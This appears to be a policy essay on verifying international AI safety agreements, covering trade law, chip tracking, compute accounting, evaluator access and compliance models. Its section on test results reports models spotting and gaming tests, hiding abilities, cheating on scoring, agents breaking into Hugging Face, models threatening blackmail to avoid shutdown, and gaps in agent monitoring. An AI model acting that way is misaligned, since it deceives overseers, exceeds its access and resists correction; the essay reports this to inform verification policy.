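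The WTO's goods and services agreements both let members take measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided the measures do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries or serve as disguised protection for local industry. A dispute over shrimp shows how strict these conditions are. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim under a related exception for natural resources, but ruled against the ban because the United States had negotiated seriously with only some exporting countries and had insisted on essentially its own programme. The Appellate Body upheld a revised ban in 2001, after the United States had offered talks to all the exporting countries and accepted comparably effective foreign programmes.

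A group on AI safety could apply this directly. It should judge each model individually rather than by its country of origin. A rule that admits any model with an independent audit has a good chance of surviving a WTO challenge, even if most of the models it excludes are American. A ban on every model from a non-member country would probably fail, because it would also exclude an American company that had passed the audit. The Montreal Protocol similarly exempts non-members that comply, and no government ever challenged its trade limits at the WTO.

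Governments could also invoke national security. The main exception covers action that a member considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, in war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that it could examine whether such an emergency existed, and found that one did between Russia and Ukraine. In 2022 other panels rejected the United States' claim that its steel tariffs met the test. A general fear of future AI would probably not count as an emergency, although a wave of attacks by AI agents on hospitals might. A separate exception covers measures that the UN Charter requires for peace and security, but the Security Council would have to order them, and either leading state could veto the order.

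Losing a WTO case may have few consequences. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses before a panel can prevent a final ruling by appealing to the empty body, as the United States did in a dispute over steel. The EU, Japan, China and several others have agreed to use a substitute appeals process among themselves, so China could still obtain a final ruling against the EU. The United States has not joined, and would be more likely to answer a penalty with its own tariffs than by bringing a case.

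Smaller states still have reason to follow trade law. They depend on it more than the United States does, and if the group ignored it, Norway would find it harder to complain the next time another state discriminated against its exports.

### Terms that a very small state could meet

A treaty written for countries with large data centres could be too demanding for a government with two AI specialists. The IAEA faced the same problem with its inspections under the non-proliferation treaty, because most states without nuclear weapons had no reactor and hardly any nuclear material. In the early 1970s the agency began offering them a *small quantities protocol*, which suspends most of the usual procedures. The conditions included having no more than ten tonnes of natural uranium and no material in a nuclear facility.

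The original protocol waived too much. The state did not have to give the agency an initial inventory of its nuclear material, and the agency had no practical right to inspect, so the agency had to take the state's word that it qualified. A government could also build most of a reactor before telling anyone, because it had to give notice only six months before nuclear material arrived.

In 2005 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency tightened the terms of the small quantities protocol. A state that has or plans a nuclear facility can no longer use it. States that still qualify must submit an inventory and report a decision to build a facility as soon as they make it, and the agency may inspect them. But the board could not impose the new terms on states that already had a protocol, so the agency had to ask each of them to agree. Around 100 states now have a protocol, and some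 still had the old version about two decades after the change.

An AI treaty could offer a similar protocol to any state without a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, the size above which the MIRI draft requires monitoring. Sierra Leone would then have four duties:

1. declare once that it has no larger group of chips, and update the declaration every year;
2. name an office that receives warnings and preserves evidence after an incident;
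3. notify the other parties when it decides to license a larger data centre;
4. admit inspectors if another party has credible evidence that the declaration is wrong.

In return, it would receive the same warnings as Japan. Its budget contribution could follow the United Nations scale, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests, unless the council sets a higher minimum. The lowest rate on that scale is 0.001%, or $2,000 a year towards a $200 million budget.

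The limit should also count computing power that companies registered in Sierra Leone rent abroad. Otherwise a foreign laboratory could set up a shell company in Freetown, rent thousands of chips in another unmonitored country and train a model under the lightest rules available.

The treaty should let a majority of parties tighten the protocol for everyone, so that no party can keep an outdated version. It should also end the exemption automatically when a government approves a larger data centre. Saudi Arabia kept the old small quantities protocol for years while building its first research reactor, and gave it up only at the end of 2024.

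## Which safety measures can an outside state check?

An outside state can find most large data centres from satellite images, and its inspectors could count the chips inside if the host let them in. It is much harder to check what the chips are doing. No state or company has a reliable way to check whether a model is safe.

The table ranks seven measures from easiest to hardest to verify. The order is approximate because it depends on how much access a company or its government allows. *Weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Alignment* is the work of making a model pursue the goals its developers intend.

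| Measure | Evidence needed | Who can obtain it | How a breach could be missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence of large data centres | Satellite images, building permits, power records | Almost any state, since satellite images are on sale | The owner disguises the site or splits it into small ones |
| 2. Chip stocks | Production and sales records, and a count on site | Chip suppliers and their governments; inspectors, if the host admits them | Smuggled chips never enter the records |
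| 3. Testing before release | A tester's report, and proof that the company released the same model | Testers the company admits | The company changes the model after the test |
| 4. Size of training runs | Logs of the chips' work, checked against measurements | Inspectors with access to the data centre | The company spreads the training over many sites or disguises it as ordinary use |
| 5. Security of model weights | Security audits and mock attacks | Auditors the company admits; intelligence agencies | A thief copies the weights and leaves no trace |
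| 6. Internal use | Records of what agents did, and interviews with staff | The company; evaluators with similar access to employees | The company keeps some work out of its logs, or fails to notice what an agent did |
| 7. Quality of alignment work | An understanding of why the model behaves as it does | Nobody, reliably | The model behaves well only in tests |

Testing before release ranks fairly high because an outside tester can at least confirm that a test took place, but it is far harder to establish whether the test found the model's real dangers.

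### Finding data centres and chips

A data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for a building of its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can find most sites this large, unless the owner hides them. That conclusion rests on a single study, in which a program searching satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The MIRI draft would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s, and a group near that size is far too small for a satellite to find.

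Epoch AI has located sites that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for the largest sites. It has also linked 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, but that would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. A government might therefore be able to hide a site with tens of thousands of chips.

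*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the start. For chips already in use, the paper describes a procedure that governments could set up within a year.

1. Each government declares its data centres and lists the AI chips in them.
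2. Inspectors visit and look for a random sample of those chips by their identity numbers.
3. They install cameras and watch the exits, so that nobody can quietly remove chips later.
4. Owners report every sale or transfer to a central register.

Inspectors can catch a large fraud by checking a small sample. If 5% of the declared chips were missing, a random sample of 60 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. But inspectors can only sample the sites that a government has declared.

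Checking a chip's location remotely would be less intrusive. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make a different chip reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a secure version would take two to four years. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that estimates location in a similar way. The software may help against smugglers, but a government that controls the building where the chips are kept has far more time and money to defeat it.

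### Checking what the chips are doing

If the United States promised that no American company would use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model, the limit in the MIRI draft, inspectors who had found all the chips would still have to establish that companies weren't using them for such training. One method is to rerun part of the companies' computations.

1. The company logs each job, with its code, its data and regular copies of the model's weights.
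2. The inspectors choose a few segments of the log at random.
3. A separate computing centre, which both sides trust, repeats each segment from one saved copy to the next.
4. The centre reports only whether the results match, so the company's secrets stay inside.
5. The inspectors add up the verified work and compare it with the total that the chips could have done.

Researchers call the last step *compute accounting*, and it leaves little room for error. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need about 280,000 of them at full speed, so to rule one out, the company would have to account for more than 96% of its chips' time. The company could also overstate how much computing its declared runs used. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. A company that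 claimed this repetition without doing it could hide a run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the limit.

A simpler method needs no access to code. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust its weights, whereas a model that answers users' questions mostly sends and receives text. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and restrict the connections between groups. Each group could then still serve users but could not usefully join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart thought this could be done within a year with existing equipment. The restrictions would also obstruct some permitted uses, such as models that process video, and better techniques for training over slow connections might defeat them.

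A company can prove that the model it released is the one it gave to testers. To do this, it uses a protected area of the chip to compute a digital fingerprint of the weights and code, which changes if either is altered. But companies often adjust a model between outside testing and release, and a mismatch does not show whether the change was dangerous.

Internal use is harder to verify, because inspectors must know about every copy of the model before they can monitor what it does. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising option is to keep the weights in a few closely watched data centres, with security strong enough to stop the company's own staff from removing them. This arrangement would fail if inspectors missed even one copy.

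### Which methods are ready?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines such methods in six layers. Each layer, if fully built, could reveal a violation on its own, so a violator would have to get past all six. The layers cover only work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

1. Security features built into AI chips record what the chips do.
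2. Devices on the network copy the data that passes between chips.
3. Sensors measure things such as electricity use, which inspectors compare with the declared work.
4. Employees report violations through a whistleblower programme.
5. Inspectors interview employees.
6. Intelligence agencies gather information by spying.

The first three layers, which are technical, still have unsolved problems, and Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. States could use the other three much sooner because they already have long experience with such methods. How well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

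Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible each method is and how long it would take to prepare.

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspections on site | High | Under 1 year |
| Restricted connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | High | Under 1 year |
| Remote location checks | High | 2–4 years |
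| Fingerprints that match the tested and released models | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Repeating part of the declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof devices that monitor chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

These estimates date from November 2024. They assume strong political will and count from when the work is funded. But Scher and Thiergart point out that access can often replace technology. Inspectors who are allowed to read a company's code don't need a tamper-proof monitor, although few companies would let foreign officials do so.

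Research published in 2026 has mostly produced designs and assessments. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips. The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, but someone would still have to work out from the recordings whether the chips had been used to break a rule. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines limits on research itself, which would matter more if better techniques let developers build dangerous models with fewer chips.

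*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspections as "currently deployable". It also cites an earlier judgement that the strictest audits, with short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample chips, are not yet feasible. No two rival governments are publicly known to have tried any of these methods on each other's data centres.

### Why test results are weak evidence

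If Japan's AI safety institute had full access to a new American model, it could learn a good deal about what the model is able to do. For example, if the model broke into a simulated network, the institute would know it had that ability. The institute would learn much less if the model did nothing wrong.

The model may have recognised the test, in which case it might behave differently in real use. Developers have reported cases where models wrote, in their reasoning before answering, that a situation looked artificial, and Britain's testing institute, AISI, has seen the same in its tests. A model that recognises a test might also hide an ability on purpose, and Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to rule this out for sufficiently advanced systems.

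Tests can easily miss rare behaviour, even if the model does not detect that it is being tested. If an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of catching it. A company that then ran the agent on a million tasks could expect about 100 incidents.

Results also depend on how long testers let a model work and how persistently they look for flaws. AISI found in 2026 that models got further through its simulated network attacks when it gave them more time. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers could not use them. If it had stopped there, it would have reported no serious problem. But it later combined the flaws with another technique and took control of the agent's session in about half its attempts, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*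 (2025).

Sometimes a model cheats by exploiting a fault in the scoring program instead of solving the task. Suppose it solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. It scores 70% if testers count cheating as success, 50% if they count it as failure, and 62.5% if they leave out the 20 tasks it cheated on. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, ran into this problem in 2026 and warned that its figures for one leading model were not robust. Cheating can also be dangerous. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

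Evaluators are cautious about their results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific setting of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said results become less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of agents.

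Tests can also exaggerate a danger. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that models threatened to expose a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down, but the researchers had deliberately closed off the models' other options. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an AISI report that criticised many tests of secret misbehaviour for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. A smaller state should therefore be careful about citing one alarming test as proof of a broken promise, just as it should be about accepting a clean one.

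Access to a company's internal systems helps, but it can also show how little the company itself can guarantee. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, after testing it for three weeks. If that system can miss what an agent does, OpenAI can't use its records to prove that its agents have behaved well.

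### What is left for a state without inspectors

Sierra Leone has no spy satellites, no intelligence officers in California and no testing institute. It can still buy satellite images of a large data centre or look up Epoch AI's findings. For almost everything else, it depends on what others discover and choose to share.

| Source | Reports to | What Sierra Leone would see |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and the public | Published reviews, possibly with deletions |
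| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Findings that Anthropic has agreed to publish |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI and, in part, the public | Published findings |
| International network of institutes | Its member governments | Published methods and joint exercises |
| Whistleblowers | Usually an American or European authority | Little, unless the authority or the press passes it on |

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

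Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require deletions in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

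Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a public authority that can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only publish what it finds, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

A foreign government can still learn more from METR's reviews than from the company's publications. For one review of an Anthropic risk report, METR read five passages that the company had removed from the public version. It also read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Sierra Leone can read METR's conclusions for free, but it has no right to see the evidence or choose what METR reviews next.

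Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, for its work and already runs a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide notes that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

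**Evaluators at OpenAI.** OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks.

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will study models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish findings.
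- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

The work covers some of the hardest measures to verify, but the access is narrower than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If Apollo is contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved, it must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.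 Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for a joint risk report. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies had a say in which non-public evidence METR could publish. None of these arrangements covers a Chinese laboratory.

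Governments founded a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. In early 2025 it had ten members, including Kenya, Singapore, Japan and Canada, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. The institutes compare methods and run joint tests, from which a small team can learn how to test models in its own languages.

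The network cannot demand a model from a company or inspect a laboratory. Each institute answers to its own government, and its access to unreleased models depends on separate agreements. In 2025, Scale AI, an American data company, and the US government set up a testing scheme that let companies decide whether to share their results with institutes abroad, as FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports. Kenya therefore gains expertise as a member but has no right to see what the British or American institute finds. Sierra Leone was not a founding member and can use only what the network publishes.

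**Whistleblowers.** An employee may know that a company skipped a test or failed to report what an AI agent did, which satellites can't detect. Scher and Thiergart suggest offering whistleblowers asylum and a reporting channel that can withstand state surveillance. They also propose that inspectors interview staff in neutral places.

Existing reporting channels lead mainly to authorities where the companies are based or sell their products. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about serious dangers. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of these reports. Since November 2025, the EU's AI Office has had an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Neither channel's rules require anyone to forward a report to Kenya, even if it concerns a Kenyan hospital.

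Employees also take a personal risk. OpenAI fired three people in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Kenya could open its own confidential channel and offer residence to an employee who used it, but it could not protect that person's job in San Francisco or stop a prosecution in China.

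## How does weak verification change the bargain?

When outsiders can rarely check whether a state is keeping a promise, the promise's value depends largely on what the state would gain by breaking it. A small model shows this relationship. Its numbers are all illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI.

### When it pays to keep a promise

Suppose the United States has promised Norway that no American company will give an AI agent unmonitored access to the open internet during training. Three quantities matter.

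- *g* is what the United States gains if it lets a company break the promise, for instance through faster progress.
- *L* is what it loses if somebody finds out, such as trade, cooperation or Norway's side of the bargain.
- *p* is the chance that somebody does find out.

The United States keeps the gain from breaking its promise whether or not anyone catches it. So a government that weighs only p, L and g will keep its promise if p × L is at least g.

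If a state gains 10 from breaking its promise (g) and loses 40 if caught (L), the chance of detection (p) must be at least 0.25 to deter it. If Norway is the only state watching and would detect 10% of breaches, the expected loss is 4, which is less than the gain. If Japan and Canada also watch, each with an independent 10% chance of detecting a breach, the chance that all three miss it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Together they detect about 27% of breaches, which raises the expected loss to almost 11, slightly more than the gain.

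This works only if the three states have separate sources. If they all rely on the same METR review or the same satellite images, they will all see a breach or all miss it, and p stays at 10%. If about half of each state's chance of detecting a breach comes from a shared source, the three together detect about 19% of breaches, which is too few. Most smaller states depend on the same few published reports. They would do better to divide the work, with Norway studying satellite images, Japan following chip sales and Canada running a channel for whistleblowers.

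The loss L depends on who was wronged. Suppose the United States makes the promise only to Kenya, which can impose a loss of at most 4. The United States then gains by breaking its promise even if Kenya detects every breach, so better verification would not help. Kenya needs other states to respond as well. Ten states that each imposed a loss of 4 would bring L back to 40, but Kenya would first have to show them its evidence and convince them.

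The model underestimates how likely governments are to keep some promises. Governments also keep their word because their own law requires it or because they think the rule is sensible. The gain from hiding an incident, g, is also usually much smaller than the gain from escaping a limit on training. If g is 1, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter hiding an incident as long as L is at least 10.

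### False alarms

Monitoring can also lead to false accusations against a state that has kept its promise. A Kenyan hospital might find traces of an AI agent in its network, and Kenya might accuse an American company of failing to report the intrusion, when in fact a criminal gang was running a model it had downloaded.

Suppose outsiders check 2,000 promises made by leading states, which have broken 100 of them. The monitoring detects half of these breaches, which gives 50 correct alarms. It also raises false alarms over 5% of the 1,900 promises that were kept, which gives 95. About two alarms in three are therefore false, because the states keep far more promises than they break.

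Kenya could wait for a second, independent check before it accuses anyone. If that check is as accurate as the first, it confirms 25 of the 50 correct alarms and about 5 of the 95 false ones, so more than 80% of the confirmed alarms are right. But the two checks together catch only 25 of the 100 breaches. That is exactly the minimum in the first example, so it would be too low if L were any smaller.

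False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply. If other states punish a state 5% of the time when it complies, cheating raises its chance of punishment by only p minus 5%. In the example, p would have to reach 30% instead of 25%, so three watchers who detect 27% of breaches would no longer be enough. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) draws the same conclusion from its own model. More frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain because a state that complies may be punished anyway.

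### Leaks

The risk that sensitive findings leak grows with the number of governments that receive them. If each of 20 governments has an independent 2% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 33% (1 − 0.98^20).

The table compares this risk with the benefit of more watchers, assuming that each recipient detects 10% of breaches from its own sources and has a 2% chance of leaking.

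| Recipients | Chance that at least one detects a breach | Chance that at least one leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 27% | 6% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |

If all 20 governments receive the same report and have no other source, the chance of detection stays near 10%, but the risk of a leak rises to 33%. A leading state therefore has a reason to prefer three recipients to 20, even if it intends to keep its promise. It also has a reason to choose them carefully, because attackers look for the weakest recipient. An office in Freetown with two specialists would be easier to break into than Britain's AI Security Institute.

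### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman ask why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons, although arms races are expensive for both sides. They argue that inspections must reveal enough to reassure each side that the other is complying, but not so much that the inspecting side could use the information to win a war or an arms race. When no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states make no deal. In their model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could inspect more closely.

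Their evidence comes from three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to give up its weapons of mass destruction, and by 1996 it had suspended the programmes. But it kept obstructing inspectors, mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at his Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials wrongly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

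Another possible explanation is that Iraq saw little point in opening up because it doubted the United States would ever lift its sanctions. Both explanations may be true. A state that expects punishment whatever it does loses little more by being caught, so L is small.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but could not agree on limits for armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, so spies and newspapers could keep count, and the naval treaties needed no inspections. Limits on air forces would have required inspectors in factories that also made civil aircraft. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were and given France reason to doubt Britain's guarantee against a German attack.

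In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty between the two sides succeeded with a narrower arrangement. A sensor at the gate of a missile factory showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of permitted missiles.

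These cases support the theory, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and much of the evidence is what officials said at the time. A government that did not want to disarm could have used secrecy as an excuse. Still, the cases are significant, because their arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

AI makes the conflict sharper because an inspector can take a model home by copying its weights, which is impossible with a missile. American officials would worry about who could steal the inspectors' notes, even if the inspectors came from Norway, which is not a military rival of the United States. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) concludes that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with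 China* (Korea Times, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise.

Outsiders also start with less information about China. According to Concordia AI, a research group cited in the same article, only five of the ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor from outside. A smaller state will therefore probably find it easier to hold the United States to a promise than to hold China to one, although the United States is more hostile to making such a promise.

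### What states promise instead

Negotiators who cannot agree on inspections tend to limit whatever they can check without them, even if it matters less. The naval treaties limited battleship building for more than a decade, while countries continued to arm in other ways. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set up close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. The AI equivalent would be a treaty that counts chips but leaves companies free to run agents internally as they like.

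The September agreement between Washington and Beijing fits this pattern, because it contains nothing about slowing AI development, as the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* notes. Weak verification was probably not the main reason for this omission, because Trump rejected any such limit on principle. The newsletter also relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to test each other's public models. Such tests would have exposed relatively little, since anyone can use a public model.

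Leading states will also resist giving inspection rights to everyone. They can reasonably cite the leak calculation, but they could also use it as a pretext if they have something to hide, and a smaller state may not be able to tell the difference. A most-favoured-nation clause could make the problem worse, because a leading state that had to admit every government on equal terms might admit none.

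Smaller states will discount any promise they cannot check. Suppose Norway would value a limit on training at 100 if the United States kept it, but puts the chance of that at 10%. The promise is then worth 10 to Norway. A promise of incident warnings might be worth only 15 if kept, but if Norway puts the chance of that at 90%, the promise is worth 13.5, and Norway should offer more for it than for the limit on training. The discount also affects honest governments, because an American president who sincerely meant to keep a limit on training would get little in return for promising it and would have less reason to offer it.

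### One inspectorate for everyone

Twenty governments could rely on a single international team that gave them only its verdict, instead of each inspecting separately. Only the team would receive the sensitive results, so the chance of a leak in the example would fall from 33% to 2%. Sierra Leone would receive the same verdict as Japan without employing any inspectors. Acting on one finding instead of 20 competing ones should also make a joint response by the members more likely, and so increase L.

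Coe and Vaynman point out that a third party that reports only on compliance removes, in principle, the conflict between openness and security. Both sides still have to trust it to report a breach and to keep everything else secret. The UN inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be such a body, but the United States reportedly used them to gather intelligence. Relying on a single team also gives up the benefit of separate sources. The team has to detect at least 25% of breaches by itself, and if someone bribes or infiltrates it, there is no other source to catch the breaches it misses or hides.

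Devices like the sensor at the missile factory would help because inspectors cannot leak information they have not seen. Some AI equivalents could still take years to develop.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes giving the work to a network of national safety institutes. The institutes would audit a company's models, security and internal governance, and could pause development if they judged the risk unacceptable. But an American company would obey a pause only if American law required it to, so the United States would first have to give the network that power. The risk of leaks would also rise again if staff from many countries saw the evidence.

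### Limits on something countable

Negotiators can replace a vague goal with something inspectors can measure. A promise to train models safely might become a limit on the computing operations in a training run. A duty to report "serious incidents" might become a duty to report every time an AI agent enters a computer system without the owner's permission. The parties then have less to argue about, and an honest company is less likely to break the rule by accident.

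American law already demands such precision when the government committee that reviews foreign investments makes agreements with companies to reduce security risks. These agreements must be effective, verifiable, and open to monitoring and enforcement. A former member of the committee's staff applies that test to Trump's accord with six AI companies in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The accord describes what its signatories "believe" each company "should" do, so nobody can prove that a company has broken a promise worded that way.

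Under a measurable limit, the danger can change while the number stays the same. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on computing power would not stop progress, because developers would still find better data and methods. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that would have taken 8 × 10²⁴ at the start.

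Experts also disagree about where to set the threshold. The proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would regulate models above thresholds that range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. One proposal would have governments review the threshold at least once a year, and some researchers think it may need revision every couple of months. A smaller state that obtains such a limit should therefore also ask for a vote on revisions, or the limit could soon have little effect.

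### Brakes at agreed warning signs

A promise could also take effect only when certain signs of danger appear. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) suggests that the two countries negotiate when to slow down instead of how fast to go, and she lists five kinds of warning sign. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering.

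1. AI does a rapidly growing share of AI research without human help.
2. Models make more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests.
3. Models move sharply towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities.
4. A developer's use of chips rises unusually fast.
5. Developers adopt practices that leave people much less able to see what their systems are doing.

Developers would have to slow or pause specified steps once the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than the safeguards against it. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but she wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the rational choice, which is the condition in the model above.

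Such a promise is easier to sign because neither country has to give up anything at first, and they don't have to agree on privacy, censorship or military uses of AI. But it takes effect when cheating is most tempting. If the gain from cheating rises from 10 to 30 as a company nears a decisive advance, the chance of detection has to rise from 25% to 75% to deter it. Outsiders could probably observe only one of the five signs directly, the use of chips. They would have to learn about the other four from the company or from evaluators inside it.

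The parties would also argue about whether a sign had appeared. One researcher cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends first deciding what evidence would convince policymakers, then designing tests to produce it. His example is a controlled trial of whether a model can help non-experts make a biological weapon. A clear result would be hard to dispute, but such a trial takes time. Two other researchers would instead make developers prove that a model is safe. That would protect smaller states better when the evidence is uncertain, but it would hold back more harmless models, and companies would resist it strongly.

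*International Agreements on AI Safety* itself proposes a simpler trigger, a threshold for the computing power used in training. Audits would begin as soon as a model crossed it, whether or not anyone had seen a warning sign. The two ideas could work together, because auditors already in place would be more likely to notice Wagman's signs. A smaller state with no auditors could at least ask to be notified within a day whenever a sign appeared.

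### Ways out

Governments sign more readily when they know how an agreement can end. Finke reviewed earlier treaties on nuclear, biological and naval weapons and on the environment, and found that none sets conditions for ending its limits altogether. Most only have rules for how a dissatisfied state can leave.

Finke recommends a five-year term for an agreement capping computing power. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a party could leave with four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. The most likely reason to leave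 would be that someone outside the agreement had begun to build one.

A legal exit makes secret cheating less attractive, because a government that comes to see the agreement as dangerous can leave openly, and the others then have four months to prepare. But the verification problem returns when the parties must decide whether to raise the cap. Finke rates a fixed date as easy to verify but a poor guide to the danger, and progress in safety as a better guide but harder to verify. The parties could wait for a period without AI incidents, which is easy to count, but someone who wanted the cap to stay could cause an incident on purpose.

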